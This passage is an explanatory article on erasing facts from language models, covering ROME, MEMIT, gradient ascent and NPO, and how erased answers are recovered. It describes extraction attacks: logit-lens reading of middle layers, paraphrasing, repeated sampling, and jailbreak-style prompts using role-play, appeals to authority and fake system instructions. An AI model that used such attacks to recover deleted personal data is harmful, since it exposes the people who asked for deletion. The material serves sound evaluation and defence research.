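# Defending erased facts in language models against recovery: fact erasure, empty responses and refusal targets

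## What it means to erase a fact from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on a lot of text to predict what comes next. In training, it learns facts such as which country a city is in, who runs a company, and sometimes a private person's phone number. Erasing a fact means changing the trained model so that it no longer gives one particular answer, without changing anything else it can do. Researchers usually call this work "machine unlearning", a term that covers several different aims. Erasure is difficult because a model can stop giving an answer but still store it in a form that someone can extract.

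### From a prompt to the next word

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. Take the prompt "Seville is a city in the country of". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

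Here vᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Spain", 3 for "Portugal" and 1 for "Italy", their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

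In this line of research, a fact is a pair of a prompt and its answer. The pair expresses a triple of subject (Seville), relation (is in the country of) and object (Spain), which other wordings could also express. Facts with the same relation and answer, such as the one about Valencia, are called neighbouring facts. It is hard to erase the fact about Seville without disturbing them.

The logits come at the end of a long computation. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Each layer adds two things to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately:

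hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

The vector hˡ is the hidden state after layer l. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get the logits.

A hidden state from a middle layer has the same length as the final one, so we can multiply it by W too. This method, called the logit lens, treats the hidden state at layer 20, say, as if it were the final one and computes the next-token probabilities it would produce. On GPT-2, the early layers tend to yield nonsense or shallow guesses, a decent guess forms somewhere in the middle, and the later layers refine it. The method works because each layer adds to a running total, which keeps the hidden states in roughly the same coordinates across layers. But on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the lens can give nothing interpretable before layer 21. So an answer that doesn't show up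 in the logit lens may still be in the hidden state, in a form the lens can't decode.

### Why erase a fact, and why not retrain

Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and found that the recurring motives were to remove personal information that a model has memorised, copyrighted text, and knowledge that would help someone do harm. Some of the pressure is legal, because Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as datasets, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that the question is still open.

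CNIL, the French data protection authority, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that people must be able to exercise their rights on the model itself, unless the model counts as anonymous. CNIL acknowledges in the same guidance that this raises "particular and unprecedented difficulties" and asks for proportionate solutions. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a trade-press account, the authority accepts periodic retraining to handle many requests at once, and output filters where retraining would be disproportionate.

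Researchers practise erasure on facts such as those about Seville because the answers are short and easy to check. Nobody has a legal claim to have these facts erased.

The obvious way to erase a fact is to remove the text that contains it from the training data and train the model again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology text that might be relevant to weapons. Filtering the text took less than 1% of the computation that training required. Most of the computation went into training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and these models were small and not intended to be competitive. A developer who receives deletion requests every week cannot retrain a model for each one. The filter was also imprecise, removing over 8% of the pretraining documents to get rid of one area of biology.

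A single well-known fact might be harder to remove from the training data, since many pages state or imply that Seville is in Spain. Retraining without those pages also doesn't guarantee what the model will output because, as Bogen and colleagues stress, these models generalise beyond their training data. A model that was never trained on the sentence "Seville is in Spain" could still infer the country from Andalusian train timetables.

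### Changing the weights instead

The cheaper course is to alter the weights, the learned numbers inside the finished model. One way is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on chosen examples. The developer assembles a forget set, the examples to be erased, and a retain set, the examples whose answers must stay intact. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the usual form of the training loss, the quantity that training drives down:

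L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The first term falls as the model moves away from the unwanted answers, and the second rises if the model drifts on the retain set. λ sets the weight of the second term. In the running example, the forget set might contain the Seville prompt and a few rewordings, and the retain set might contain prompts about Valencia and Lisbon and some ordinary text. In the older theory of unlearning, every training example belongs to one set or the other. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, note that work on removing capabilities instead uses curated examples, which need not appear in the training data.

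The other way is model editing, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights to alter the answer to a given prompt. Most experiments on erased facts use one of two methods.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled the subject's name in a prompt, then restored the hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. One important group of these states was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where the MLPs contributed most of the effect. ROME therefore treats a matrix in one middle MLP as a lookup table that takes a key for the subject and returns a value encoding what the model associates with that subject. An optimiser finds a new value that makes the desired answer likely. A formula then changes the matrix so that the old key returns the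 new value, while changing the results for other keys as little as possible. In the paper's example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. It computes the hidden state that would convey the new answer at the top of a range of layers, then has each MLP in the range contribute a share of the difference between the current state and that one. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the range was layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the model produced the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied to one fact after another. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative of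 its class.

ROME and MEMIT were designed to write a new answer into a model, but erasing a fact does not specify what the new answer should be. To erase "Spain" as the completion of "Seville is a city in the country of", a developer can lower the probability of "Spain" without naming a replacement, or raise the probability of a stock reply such as "I don't know". Either objective can be used with either method, and the choice of objective makes a large difference to whether the erased answer can be recovered.

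### Three things that erasure can mean

If the edit has worked, the weakest claim one can make is that the model no longer completes the prompt with "Spain". A stronger claim is that nobody with a stated level of access and effort can recover the answer. A separate claim is that the model behaves as if it had never seen the fact.

In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. The altered model must be approximately indistinguishable from one that a developer retrained without the forget set. Training a model to refuse, or overwriting its answer, does not count by this standard, however well it works. They complain that most benchmarks check only that the expected answer doesn't appear. A model that refuses every question about the forget set does very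 well on such a check, but it may look nothing like a retrained model. They also point out that it is unclear how much else should be erased with a fact. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", the model may or may not also need to lose the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The same question arises for Seville and the language its people speak.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a model can withhold an answer without losing it. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits. If moving the hidden state along some direction changes every logit equally through the matrix W, the output probabilities stay the same. Information stored along that direction doesn't show in the output, but it is fully available to anyone who reads the hidden state. The paper's theorem shows that leakage at the output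 can fall to zero while the hidden state keeps an arbitrarily large amount of information.

This proves only that the situation is possible, so the team looked for it in models that had already gone through unlearning. They trained small decoders on the models' hidden states. When asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a Llama-2 model treated with NPO, a common unlearning method, answered 2004. A decoder a few layers below the output produced the correct answer, 2005. The same pattern held across three benchmarks.

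Matching only the outputs of a retrained model does not make the answer unrecoverable either. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs agreed almost perfectly with the oracle's on both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the matched one learned it much faster. A network with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, which suggests that the matched model's weights had retained information about Korean. Even a model that really was retrained without the fact may still infer the answer from other training data.

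Papers differ on what separates erasing a fact from hiding it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. NPO passes that test, even though, as the paper acknowledges, light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes most gradient-based methods as "behavioral suppression" and reserves "true forgetting" for equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the data. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a report that a method "erases" a fact means little without knowing which recovery attempts the method had to withstand.

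### Access to the model, and the first comparison under attack

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, so they can run the model privately, inspect every hidden state and train the model further.

Releasing a model with open weights gives everyone white-box access. A company that keeps its weights private can filter outputs, watch for suspicious prompts and replace the model when someone finds a leak. Once it releases them, it can't do any of this for downloaded copies, or recall them. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making open models resist tampering. Their own models, trained on data with dangerous text filtered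 out, resisted up to 10,000 steps. This is a good reason to filter training data, but filtering doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, judged erasure by whether an attacker could recover the fact. They took facts that GPT-J knew, erased them one at a time with ROME or MEMIT under six different objectives, and then tried to recover them with white-box and black-box attacks. The white-box attacks used the logit lens, which showed that an erased answer often appeared among the most likely tokens in the middle layers and disappeared by the final one. When they used ROME to make the model output the word "dummy" in place of the answer, their best attack still had the right answer among its 20 candidates 38% of the time. They repeated the comparison on GPT2-XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2,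 so the evidence comes from models that are small by present standards.

Later studies extended the approach to images and refusals. Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, where an attacker can vary the picture as well as the wording. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to reply "I don't know" can refuse a large share of questions about the forget set and still retain much of the knowledge, which shows up in multiple-choice questions on the same material.

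## Testing whether an erased fact can be recovered, and what the erasure cost

To test an erasure, researchers need facts that the model could reliably state before the erasure, a rule for deciding when an attack has recovered one, and a measure of what else the model lost. Patil and colleagues designed such a test for GPT-J, and it can be used with any training objective.

### Choosing the facts

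If a model never knew that Seville is in Spain, an attempt to recover that fact after erasure will usually fail, and the erasure will look successful. Patil and colleagues therefore gave the model each prompt before editing and kept a fact only if the right answer appeared in the output. They used two collections: CounterFact, which has sentences to complete, and zsRE, which has short questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-J knew 34% of the facts with one-token answers in CounterFact and 25% in zsRE. The right answer also had to have a probability of at least 2% before editing, because a drop from near zero would mean little. That left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

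Another approach is to teach the model invented facts and then erase them. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, so they know where it learned the facts. They can also train a second copy without the facts to be erased, for comparison. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), who used TOFU in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, caution that real deletion requests may involve information that is more redundant and more dependent on context.

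An evaluation can also keep every question and adjust the score. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) divides the model's accuracy after erasure by its accuracy before, and subtracts the result from 1. A model that falls from 50% to 10% on the forget set scores 0.8.

### Counting guesses

An attack on an erased fact produces a set of candidate answers. The size of this set, B, is the attack's budget, and the attack succeeds if the right answer is anywhere in the set. Over N erased facts,

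AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

where yᵢ is the right answer to fact i, Cᵢ is the set of candidates for it, and the bracketed term is 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

Earlier work on extraction counted only the first answer (B = 1). Patil and colleagues consider this too strict a test of a successful attack, and describe three situations in which the right answer only has to be among several guesses. Someone breaking into an account can often try more than one password. Someone who wants to harass a person can write to ten possible email addresses without learning which is right. A person who has asked for their work address to be deleted may want to check that it was, and since they already know the address, they would hardly be satisfied if some method reliably produced it among ten candidates.

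Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about repeated guessing in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. An attacker can check a phone number or credit card number outside the model, so getting it on the sixth attempt may do as much harm as getting it on the first.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of candidates allowed. Against the "dummy" edit on GPT-J, the best attack succeeded 38% of the time with 20 candidates and 18% of the time with one. Allowing more than 20 added little.

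An attack with a large budget can also succeed by guessing. Someone who has never used the model could list 20 plausible countries for Seville and would almost certainly include Spain. Running the same attack on a model that never learned the fact would help separate recovery from guessing. Patil and colleagues report no such baseline, so their figures are better for comparing objectives than for estimating how much knowledge is left.

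### Three ways to collect candidates

Two of the attacks read the middle layers with the logit lens, so they need white-box access.

The Head Projection attack pools the k most likely tokens from each of several layers. Taking two tokens from each of ten layers, for example, gives a budget of 20 candidates. The attack works when an erased answer, such as "Spain", ranks near the top at some middle layer, even if the edit has lowered its rank by the final layer.

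The Probability Delta attack compares each layer with the next and collects the tokens whose probability rose or fell the most. Suppose "the" has a probability of 20% at two neighbouring layers, while "Spain" goes from 1% to 7%. "Spain" ranks higher by change in probability, even though "the" is more probable at both layers. If an erased answer appears in the middle layers and is gone by the end, its probability must rise and then fall, so the attack can collect it twice.

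Patil and colleagues chose the layers for both attacks using a separate set of 100 facts. They also tested only single-token answers. An attacker would have to extend these methods to recover a phone number, which takes several tokens.

The Input Rephrasing attack needs only black-box access. A second language model rewrites the prompt in several ways, and the attacker samples several answers to each version. Ten paraphrases with two samples each would again make 20 candidates. In the paper's illustration, the editor erases "Spain" as the completion of "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", but the model still answers "Spain" when the prompt ends "is located in the country of". Edits carry over to most paraphrases, but an attacker needs only one that the edit missed. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing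 raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

If one of these attacks succeeds, the answer was still recoverable. If all three fail, that is weaker evidence that it was erased, partly because the logit lens can miss an answer. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) show this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They take the hidden state at some layer of the treated model, insert it at the same layer of the original model, and let the original model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the original model can still produce the answer, the hidden state contained it. In one example, a model had been trained to reply "I don't know" about an author whose genre was historical fiction. On a scale where 1 means fully erased, the model scored 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with the insertion test. Training had shifted the hidden states into a form that the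 original model's layers could decode but the logit lens couldn't.

An attacker can also keep questioning a model after it refuses, or train it again, and none of the three attacks covers either method.

### What else the model lost

A developer could defeat every attack by wiping the model. Patil and colleagues therefore measure damage as well, in two ways.

Damage on random facts is measured after each edit by picking 100 other facts from the same collection and comparing the model's accuracy on them before and after the edit. An output counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere. This makes scoring easy, but a model that has started to write badly can still get a perfect score.

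Damage on neighbouring facts is the same comparison made on related facts, such as the one about Valencia. This test is usually harder to pass, because a crude edit might make "Spain" unlikely after any prompt about a city. That would barely affect accuracy on a random sample of facts but would badly damage the model's knowledge of Spanish cities. Patil and colleagues could measure this damage only on CounterFact, which comes with neighbouring prompts.

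Neither measure does much to check other facts about Seville, such as which river runs through it. This gap matters for ROME because ROME changes what one layer returns for the subject of the fact.

### The rewrite score

Before researchers tested edits with attacks, they usually checked whether an edit had moved the target probability as intended. The rewrite score expresses this change as a share of the largest change possible. It has two forms, one for objectives that raise a probability and one for objectives that lower it. In both, p is the probability before the edit and p* is the probability after it.

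If the edit should make some new output likely, such as "dummy", the score is

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

If the edit should make the original answer unlikely, the score is

1 − p*/p

Both equal 1 for a perfect edit and 0 for one that changed nothing, and papers often multiply them by 100.

The first form does not include the probability of the original answer. If "dummy" goes from almost zero to 98%, the score is 98, and all the other tokens share the remaining 2%. "Spain" could have most of that and be the second most likely token. The second form measures the probability of "Spain", but only at the last layer and for one wording of the prompt. If that probability falls from 80% to 0.4%, the score is 99.5. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, 0.4% is still about 200 times the average, so "Spain" may well be among the most likely tokens.

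The "dummy" edit that left 38% of answers recoverable had an average rewrite score of 99.6.

The rewrite score is still useful for catching edits that did nothing. In one run, Patil and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. Damage to random and neighbouring facts was 0.00, but so was the rewrite score, because the model had hardly changed. Head Projection recovered 99% of the answers, and Input Rephrasing recovered 76%. Since this was in effect a test of the unedited GPT-J, these figures also give a rough ceiling for each attack. Input Rephrasing misses about a quarter of answers even when nothing has been erased, so a given success rate is closer to the ceiling for this attack than for Head Projection.

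### Trading recovery against damage

Put together, the aim is to find the edited model M* that minimises

AttackSuccess@B(M*) + λ · Damage(M*, M)

where M is the model before the edit. This λ is not the one in the training loss. It says how many points of attack success a point of lost accuracy is worth. Patil and colleagues don't estimate it, because it depends on what a leak would cost and what the model is for. They report attack success and damage separately and leave the weighing to the reader.

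The following example uses invented numbers to show how the measures are used together. A developer erases ten facts from a model, one at a time, by lowering the probability of the right country. Each attack has a budget of 20.

| Erased fact | Probability before | Probability after | Rewrite score | Attacks that recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seville, Spain | 80% | 0.40% | 99.5 | all three |
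| Lyon, France | 90% | 0.09% | 99.9 | none |
| Porto, Portugal | 75% | 0.30% | 99.6 | none |
| Turin, Italy | 84% | 0.42% | 99.5 | Head Projection, Probability Delta |
| Kraków, Poland | 70% | 0.07% | 99.9 | none |
| Bergen, Norway | 65% | 0.26% | 99.6 | none |
| Ghent, Belgium | 60% | 0.30% | 99.5 | none |
| Graz, Austria | 50% | 0.10% | 99.8 | Head Projection, Probability Delta |
| Izmir, Turkey | 80% | 0.16% | 99.8 | Probability Delta |
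| Cork, Ireland | 40% | 0.12% | 99.7 | Input Rephrasing |

The average rewrite score is 99.7. Attack success at B = 20 is 30% for Head Projection, 40% for Probability Delta and 20% for Input Rephrasing. An attacker who runs all three recovers five of the ten answers but may use up to 60 candidates per fact, so 50% is not the attack success at B = 20. The rewrite scores don't help identify which facts are at risk. The attacks recover Graz and Izmir but not Ghent, even though Ghent's score is lower than both and among the lowest overall.

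Suppose the edit lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by an average of 8 percentage points. The strongest attack succeeds 40% of the time, so with λ = 1 the combined score is 40 + 8 = 48. A gentler edit that left attack success at 60% and lowered accuracy by only 2 points would score 62, which is worse. With λ = 5, the scores are 80 and 70, so the gentler edit is better. The two edits score the same at λ = 3⅓. A hospital removing a patient's name and a company removing an outdated price could reasonably choose different edits.

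### Why one answer is not enough

Many evaluations skip the attacks and ask the model each question only once. They usually rely on greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and so always gives the same answer. Most deployed systems sample instead, so the same question can get different answers.

Hayes and colleagues give a clear case of what greedy decoding misses. They were studying text that Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, had memorised, rather than erased facts. Given the start of one passage, greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. At the following position the right token was only the second likeliest, so the output went off course and never came back. With sampling, the model produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts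 is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for this passage comes to 65% after 6 attempts and 97% after 20.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argue in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that evaluators should assess a model's whole distribution of answers. Revealing a password in one answer out of a hundred can be as bad as revealing it every time. They sample many answers to a question, score each for leakage, and compute an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the probability that the next answer leaks.

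A few clean answers are weak evidence that the model won't leak the fact. If 20 sampled answers contain no leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true leak rate is still 14%. The bound falls to 3% after 100 clean answers and to 0.3% after 1,024.

Scholten and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on leakage was above 10%, though the real rates may be lower. On a TOFU question, they sampled 1,024 answers from each of several models and found that models with the same greedy score could have very different distributions. They acknowledge that the method can't detect a leak that only a paraphrase would trigger, because it samples answers to a fixed prompt.

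An average over samples can also understate the risk from a persistent user. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called *Leak@k*, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is a leakage score between 0 and 1. If every score is either 0 or 1, the metric is attack success at budget k, with all candidates sampled from the same unaltered prompt. To reduce noise, the estimate uses 200 answers per question and averages over every possible set of k answers.

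They applied it to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, and another model judged whether each answer implied the right one. This is what they found for three versions of the model:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Treated with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |

A model that had never seen the authors in the forget set (last row) still gave a matching answer to most questions within 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. NPO's high score is only 0.12 above that baseline, and some of the treated models scored below it. So repeated sampling exposes leaks that greedy decoding hides, but a high score at a large k is not evidence of retained knowledge unless a model without the knowledge scores lower.

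Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage rose steeply with k when top-p was 1 but barely rose when it was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which flattens the distribution. Sampling with a low top-p is therefore close to greedy decoding. Repeated sampling is becoming a routine check, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* includes it among three standard recovery tests.

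### Word overlap and answer probability

Full-sentence answers are often scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of the reference answer appear in the output in the same order. One TOFU question asks what the parents of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, did for a living. The reference answer is that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. One treated model answered that they were an architect and a journalist. Both occupations are wrong, but the reply scores high because it has 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the right order. A correct answer in different words can also score low.

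Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included the TOFU facts and 30 on data that didn't, then checked whether each metric could tell the two groups apart. In 79% of random pairs with one model from each group, the model trained on the facts had the higher ROUGE score, where chance would give 50%. In a similar comparison by Lee, Kim and Jo, the figures were 72% for ROUGE, 82% for the probability of the right answer, and 93% for a score based on the logit lens.

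The ranking doesn't hold in every setting. On the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports 87% for ROUGE-L and ranks it second overall among 13 metrics. Evaluators would be wise to check a metric on models with known training data before relying on it in a new setting.

Answer probability avoids the problem of matching words, but it has the same weaknesses as the rewrite score. It covers only one wording of the question, and it can be very low while the answer is still among the top few candidates. TOFU's main measure, forget quality, also depends on answer probabilities. It compares the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers, then tests statistically whether the pattern matches that of a model trained without the forget set. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a model that refuses, or gives the answers low probability, gets a high score whether or not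 the facts can be recovered by other means.

To test whether erased facts could be recovered, Gupta and colleagues applied four unlearning methods separately to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with forget-quality scores from 0.77 to 0.999 out of 1. Another language model then wrote eight kinds of attack prompts, including role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions and multiple choice, and rewrote those that failed. The attacks succeeded between 73% and 84% of the time, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning. The model that scored 0.999 gave an author's birthplace, word for word, when the prompt described the question as important and for academic research. Appeals to authority and fake system instructions worked at least 82.5% of the time on every model, while multiple choice worked between 45% and 70%.

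These numbers probably overstate the recovery. The test used only 40 questions about two authors, and a judge model counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reply about the architect and the journalist got 0.74. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed a real leak that scored 0.19. Gupta and colleagues also don't report how often the same attacks appear to succeed on a model that never learned about the two authors, and with a judge this lenient, that rate could be well above zero.

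## Training the model to give the original answer low probability

The most direct way to erase a fact is to make its answer unlikely, without specifying a replacement. Researchers call this fact erasure. For a prompt x with answer y, training adjusts the model's weights to minimise p(y | x), the probability of the answer given the prompt.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) introduced the objective in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which studied whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used the tracing experiment behind ROME to find the layers that mattered most for each fact, then edited GPT-J at various layers to test whether edits worked better in those layers. Tracing was almost useless as a guide. Across erasure and the other kinds of edit they tried, it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer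 explained. So a developer can't simply trace the Seville fact to a layer and edit there. In their image-and-text study, Patil and colleagues chose which layers to edit by trial and error.

Gradient ascent applies the same idea to a whole forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p on each example. Gradient ascent raises that loss, which is the same as minimising

L_GA = mean of log p(y | x) over the forget set

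If the answer has several tokens, log p(y | x) is the sum of their log probabilities. Since log p falls whenever p does, fact erasure and gradient ascent both lower the answer's probability, and Patil and colleagues treat them as equivalent. But the sizes of their steps can differ greatly, which affects how well the model works afterwards.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the usual rationale for gradient ascent, which is that if gradient descent taught the model the forget set, ascent should roughly undo that learning. The reversal is approximate at best, because the original training steps started from different weights and mixed the fact with everything else the model was learning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* stresses that ascent on the finished model is not the inverse of the original training.

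### What one training step does to the logits

Let a be the answer token. Its log probability is

log pₐ = vₐ − log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The derivative of this with respect to the answer's own logit is 1 − pₐ. With respect to any other logit vᵢ, it is −pᵢ. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so a step of size η has these effects:

- the answer's logit falls by η(1 − pₐ)
- every other logit rises by ηpᵢ

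Minimising pₐ instead of log pₐ multiplies both changes by pₐ, because the derivative of pₐ is pₐ times the derivative of log pₐ. The answer's logit then falls by ηpₐ(1 − pₐ), and every other logit i rises by ηpₐpᵢ.

The extra factor makes little difference at first. If the answer has a probability of 87%, its logit falls by 0.13η when we minimise log p and by 0.11η when we minimise p. Once the probability is down to 0.1%, the logit falls by 0.999η when we minimise log p but only 0.001η when we minimise p. As the answer becomes less likely, minimising log p therefore lowers its logit faster, while minimising p almost stops lowering it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) identifies the factor of 1/p in the gradient of log p as the main reason that gradient ascent goes too far.

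These formulas treat the logits as if we could set them directly. But training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training on the Seville prompt also changes the logits for the Valencia prompt. This effect is larger when the two prompts' logits depend on the weights in more similar ways. It helps the erasure extend to paraphrases, but it also damages neighbouring facts.

### An example with four tokens

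Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Spain", "Portugal", "piano" and "dummy", with logits of 5, 3, 0 and −1 after the Seville prompt. We minimise log p for "Spain" by updating the logits directly, with a step size of 1.

| Token | Start | After 5 steps | After 8 steps | After 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 87.4% | 44.9% | 0.89% | 0.002% |
| Portugal | 11.8% | 53.8% | 98.8% | 99.98% |
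| piano | 0.59% | 0.96% | 0.19% | 0.010% |
| dummy | 0.22% | 0.34% | 0.07% | 0.003% |

After five steps, "Portugal" has overtaken "Spain", and a test based only on the top answer would count the erasure as a success. Training continues, and after 11 steps "Spain" is the least likely of the four tokens, below "dummy". Its logit has dropped from 5 to −1.4, while the logit of "Portugal" has risen from 3 to 9.3. The other two logits have changed by less than 0.1. The leading rival gains most because each rival's logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so every gain makes the next one larger.

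*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a different account, in which training mainly lowers the answer's own logit and the other tokens keep their relative odds. As the answer's probability approaches zero, each rival's probability approaches pᵢ / (1 − pₐ), where pᵢ and pₐ are the rival's and the answer's probabilities before training. "Portugal" would end at 93.6%, "piano" at 4.7% and "dummy" at 1.7%. Which account better fits a real model depends on how its weights link the logits, but in both the runner-up becomes the most likely token.

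### Wrong answers, reworded answers and gibberish

In the example, the runner-up is a wrong answer, so the erased model would confidently output that Seville is in Portugal. The developer didn't choose this replacement. As Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishable Deletion*, the objective doesn't constrain the other tokens, so nothing controls where the freed probability goes.

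When answers are full sentences, the next most probable answer is often the correct answer reworded. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 10% of the TOFU data. Before unlearning, they collected alternative answers from the model and sorted them by probability. A judge model rated the most probable ones as closest in meaning to the originals. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made these likely alternatives more probable and the target answer less probable. One question was which language an invented author usually writes in. After NPO, the probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered correctly, "She mainly writes in English."

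Gradient ascent on the same data eventually made the model output the word "always" over and over. This output scored zero on every leakage metric, which would count as perfect forgetting.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), helps explain such repetition. It examines DPO (direct preference optimisation), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. During training, the model's probability became concentrated on whichever token was already most likely at each position, and even the preferred answers became less likely. A string of such tokens isn't necessarily fluent, and a model that is overconfident in a few common tokens can keep repeating them. The effect is worse when the rejected answer was already unlikely. Similarly, in the four-token example, the logit of "Portugal" rises fastest in the last few steps, when the probability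 of "Spain" is already close to zero.

Gibberish also comes from wider damage to the weights. As p approaches zero, log p goes to minus infinity, so the loss can always fall further and training keeps changing the weights. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, general performance soon dropped to zero. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one, improved briefly and then fell as well. In the smallest task, it peaked at the sixth training step. Stopping early would help, but the best time to stop varied between runs with no clear pattern.

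*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compared the direction of each gradient-ascent step with the direction that would harm performance on other data. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the harm to other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and sometimes larger.

### Limiting the collapse

One remedy is to add a retain loss, which gives the method known as gradient difference:

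L_GD = L_GA + λ · mean of −log p(y | x) over the retain set

The first term can still fall without limit, and Li and colleagues note that it tends to dominate training. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the model can produce gibberish as a result, even with the retain term.

Another remedy is to shrink the updates as the answer becomes unlikely. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* does this by multiplying each token's log p by a weight of p^α. If α is 1 and we hold the weight fixed within each step, the gradient equals that of p, so this modified gradient ascent is the same as the original form of fact erasure.

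Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the best-known method of this kind. Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO by dropping the preferred answer and keeping only the rejected one. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the current probability of the whole answer, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The gradient is the gradient of log p, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

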